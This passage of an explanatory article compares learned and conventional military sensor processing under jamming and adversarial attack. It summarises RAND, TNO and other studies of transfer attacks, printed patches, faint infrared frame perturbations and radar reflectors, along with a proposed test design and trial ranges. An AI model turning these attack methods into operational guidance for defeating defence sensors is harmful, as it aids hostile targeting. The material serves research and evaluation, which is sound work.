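An attacker may not need a copy of the enemy's network, because attacks calculated on one network often work on another. Xing and colleagues found this with networks that recognise jamming. Attacks transfer this way because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. The National Academies committee thought attacks requiring full access to a model were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems, but warned that some might still succeed by transferring from a more accessible model.

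### The case against

Networks can do better than older detectors when the signal is distorted, but the result can depend on how well they are trained. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compared a network with matched filtering followed by CFAR, using radar returns with unpredictable distortions and varying clutter. Both methods kept false alarms to one in a thousand or fewer. The network did worse than the conventional method when trained on a basic set of examples, but clearly better when the training set also included empty profiles and samples with reduced bandwidth. It still had trouble with weak echoes whose frequency was disturbed, whereas the CFAR threshold adapted to them.

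*Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (2026) surveys radar detection in a frequency band that US phone networks share with military radars. It reports that learned detectors often exceed 99% accuracy and perform well in interference. That interference is mostly accidental, so the figure is weak evidence about deliberate jamming. It also describes hybrids in which a neural network checks the signals CFAR picks out, which reduces false alarms but not missed signals.

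A learned system may also need fewer radio signals. It can navigate by matching camera images to a map instead of using satellite signals, and terminal guidance can finish an attack without the pilot's radio link. Much of this benefit comes from the camera rather than the learning, since the Tomahawk already matched images with conventional processing. However, learned methods made the technique practical with ordinary drone photographs.

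Retraining can be quick. A RAND study estimates that new software can reach a system within hours, while training its users takes weeks. Engineers can update conventional software just as quickly, and did so for GMLRS rockets in Ukraine. Unlike conventional software, a network can learn from examples of a new attack before anyone has worked out an equation for it, but someone must first notice the attack and collect the examples. Both are difficult if jamming has cut a drone's video link.

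### RAND's three-sensor scenario

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US research institute RAND, examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from US surveillance. In its scenario, neural networks analysed camera images, radar images and intercepted voice communications. Software combined the three results, and people checked anything it reported. The enemy could either hide the object or overwhelm the analysts with decoys, but the study covered only hiding and left decoys for later work.

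The first experiment measured how much an attacker gains by knowing the network. It used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of everyday object. The network was a simple one that identified 73% of the test images correctly. The attacker could change every pixel slightly.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's internal values | 8% |
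| The network's design and training data | 10% |
| The training data | 16% |
| The design | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the network was close to useless in every case, and keeping it secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. This small benefit may be peculiar to CIFAR-10. The team suggests that the dataset's images are so alike that the attacker's own collection closely resembled the defender's. A military attacker might have much less suitable data, although blurring the attacker's images raised the defender's accuracy only from 18% to 20%.

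The researchers also tried keeping spare networks, so that the defender could switch if an enemy stole one. They divided the training data among three networks, which scored only 10–12% under the attack that had left the single network at 18%. Each of the three was weaker because it had learned from only a third of the data. Giving each drone a different network to avoid shared mistakes could weaken the networks in the same way.

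In the second experiment, the team drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put printed patches on the Jeep and along its route, using patterns calculated with full knowledge of three detection networks. Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection almost to zero. The printed ones could confuse the detectors at low height, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

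Zhang and colleagues added that a detector would still find a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, even if a patch hid it in 99% of video frames. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the gaps between detections would probably be longer.

For radar, the team simulated a foot-wide metal corner reflector on each vehicle in MSTAR images. The detector's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56. This supports retraining as an effective defence, but the test covered only reflectors at the centre of the vehicle, and an enemy could move them.

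For voice intercepts, a calculated disturbance cut the accuracy of a network that identifies speakers from 82% to 70%. Plain static cut it to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate cut it to 32%. The cruder methods did more damage, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers had calculated the disturbance to fool a network that transcribes speech.

The team expected a combination of sensors to defeat most of these attacks, since a printed patch does not affect a radar. It warned against simple majority voting and cited the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. By design, each change erased the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, which the car needed to predict a collision. The danger therefore came from how the system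 handled changing classifications as well as from the recogniser.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI pose less risk than academic research implies, because they require too much knowledge and are hard to carry out. The conclusion is well supported for printed patches but does not extend to jamming, which the team did not test. Their closest test used static that, in the scenario, the sender mixes into its own transmission. The team left radar transmitters to a separate study, but argued that an enemy able to place false echoes in a radar image could fool people as well as networks, and would have no reason to settle for a signal that fooled only networks. If that is right, a recogniser's own weaknesses matter less against a capable jammer, because the jammer can defeat the radar that supplies the recogniser's images.

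### TNO's attack on a vehicle detector

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes an attack on the detector YOLOv3. The researchers trained the detector on infrared videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, filmed from 1 to 4.5 kilometres away. They calculated a single faint pattern to add to every frame, which changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range.

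A pattern calculated from videos at 1.5 kilometres cut the detector's average score at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07 out of 1. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55. Another pattern, calculated from two vehicles, cut the score on the other seven from 0.62 to 0.02. An attacker would not therefore need examples of every vehicle or distance.

The patterns did not transfer well to other cameras. One calculated for daytime infrared lowered the score by 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible-light video. One calculated for visible light had almost no effect on infrared. Each type of video had its own separately trained detector, so the change of detector may explain part of the weaker effect.

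The RAND and TNO results are compatible. Van Lier and colleagues changed the frames after the camera had recorded them. RAND's patches also worked when the team added them digitally, but failed when the pattern had to pass through the air and a real lens. To alter frames digitally in war, an enemy would need access to the camera hardware or its output, perhaps through a supplier or during maintenance. RAND's team excluded such attacks partly because an enemy with that access could do more destructive things. An enemy might still prefer a change that leaves the operator's picture looking normal.

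Van Lier and colleagues point out that their attack does not apply to detectors without deep learning, such as those that look for movement. But calculated attacks can also fool older methods. RAND's report cites earlier work in which small changes to pixels misled recognisers that used hand-designed features.

### A statistical test and a network under the same interference

Wang and Sahay (2025) came closer to a direct comparison in a more recent simulation, reported in *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*. They gave a neural network and a conventional statistical test the same data from an array of eight antennas, and each had to detect a wanted signal in the presence of an interfering one. They added a calculated disturbance and increased its strength in steps while keeping the background noise constant.

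The conventional test works with averages of the products of the antennas' outputs. Wang and Sahay proved that a disturbance of strength ε can change these averages by at most

C₁ε + C₂ε²

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the recording. A weak disturbance can therefore have only a small effect on the test, while a network has no such guarantee. The researchers suggest using both. The network gives a fast answer, and the slower test overrules it if the two disagree.

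This is good evidence that conventional processing resists weak, calculated interference better, but it doesn't extend to ordinary jamming. The proof assumes a disturbance much weaker than the received signal, and a jammer can be thousands of times stronger. Wang and Sahay acknowledge that the conventional test fails if an enemy breaks its assumptions about the statistics of the signal. In their simulation, they calculated the disturbances to fool the network rather than the conventional test.

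### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair comparison would start with raw sensor data and give the learned and conventional processors the same interference. The testers would raise the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) in steps and state where in the receiver they measured it. They would set both processors to the same false-alarm rate without jamming and give their developers the same data for training or tuning. The test should also include a type of jamming that neither developer had prepared for, and interference designed separately against each processor.

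Each output would count as correct, a visible failure or a silent failure. A visible failure is a warning, a missing output or a confidence score below a limit. The testers have to set that limit before the test because a network's confidence can stay high under jamming. For a detector, an empty list of detections would count as a silent failure if a target was present and the system gave no warning. The figures below are invented to show what the results might look like for 100 recordings at each level.

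| J/S | Processor | Correct | Visible failures | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | Conventional | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 dB | Learned | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 dB | Conventional | 75 | 21 | 4 |
| 10 dB | Learned | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 dB | Conventional | 30 | 64 | 6 |
| 20 dB | Learned | 62 | 13 | 25 |
| 30 dB | Conventional | 3 | 92 | 5 |
| 30 dB | Learned | 15 | 25 | 60 |

The learned processor gives more correct outputs than the conventional one at every level, but the ranking can change if silent failures count as worse than visible ones. Suppose a correct output is worth 1, a visible failure 0 and a silent failure −*c*. At 20 dB the conventional processor scores 30 − 6*c* and the learned one 62 − 25*c*, so the conventional one is better if *c* is more than about 1.7. At 10 dB it is better only if *c* is more than 7.5. The learned processor might be acceptable at both levels in a surveillance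 system whose reports people check, but might not be in a weapon that strikes without a check.

A real test would need far more than 100 recordings. To have an 80% chance of telling a silent-failure rate of 4% from one of 6%, the testers would need about 1,900 independent trials of each processor, though using the same recordings for both may reduce the number. Recordings alone are not enough to test a system that steers, because a drone that turns in response to a false position changes what its sensors receive next. The testers would have to fly it or simulate the whole flight.

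### Why such tests are rare

Most published tests cover one kind of processor, as with laser dazzle. One reason is that few places allow jamming, which can disrupt airliners and nearby towns. According to Defense One's *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development* (2025), a US military manual lists only two sites that regularly host GPS and mobile-phone jamming, White Sands in New Mexico and the Nevada Test and Training Range. Tests elsewhere need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had announced only ten GPS interruptions in 2025 by early December. Companies could also wait 12 to 18 months for time on an Army range, according to DefenseScoop's *Army will ‘open up’ ranges for defense vendors to speed up testing* (2026).

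Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in May 2026 that every nation has rules to control interference (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Researchers without access to a test range could use recordings from real engagements, but armed forces keep those secret. RAND's team chose voice recordings over radar emissions partly because voice data was public and let them publish an unclassified report. The National Academies committee found that the public datasets used in most research were inadequate for simulating attacks in real operations.

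Simulators often leave out what happens inside the receiver. A strong jammer can overload the amplifier or make the receiver turn down its gain, which also weakens the wanted signal. When RAND's team sent voice clips over a small radio, even the unaltered clips arrived with too much static for automatic transcription, so the team could not tell whether its calculated disturbance would have worked. Such effects could harm either learned or conventional processors, and a simulation that omits them might be wrong about which is more exposed.

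### The Pentagon's search for somewhere to jam

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, held a four-day jamming trial in Alaska. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* describes the trial as part of Artemis, a project to find cheap, long-range attack drones that can operate through jamming and spoofing. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, had started looking for a site a year earlier, and Ukraine was his first choice. C4ISRNET reported that getting approval to test there was not feasible and that other countries had restrictions similar to those in the United States. Alaska was remote enough to limit disruption from the jamming and had nearly 21 hours of daylight.

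Five companies brought drones and radios to the trial, most of which had never operated outside a laboratory. Several struggled at first to keep tracking targets and follow their routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. The trial could not separate these causes well, and it did not compare learned with conventional processing.

Much of the Army's jamming equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and at first it had less effect than the Defense Innovation Unit wanted. The jamming worked better on the second day, partly because the operators switched from command links to satellite navigation. A drone that passes such a test may still fail against a modern jammer that changes frequency.

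DIU also set up a Range Strike Group to find new sites and simplify approvals. In August 2026 the Army opened four US ranges to companies and announced a fifth in Morocco, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026). The Army planned a week of tests in September at Camp Grayling, Michigan, under jamming like that in Ukraine, and expected to repeat them every quarter.

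Using the land for tests disrupts local hunting and camping. Brewer (2026) reported in *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* that the military closed part of Camp Grayling from 7 to 22 November for combat drone trials. The closure covered the start of the deer season, and one family lost a campsite it had used since 1930. Nissen (2026) reported in *Military drone testing in Northern Michigan impacting firearm season for deer hunting* that 17 companies were bringing equipment.

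The ranges the Army opened also include part of Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to a U.S. Army article, staff there can recreate exactly the same radio environment when a developer returns with a modified system, as a comparison of two processors requires. But the Army opened the ranges for companies' internal research, and a company has little reason to publish a test in which its product did worse.
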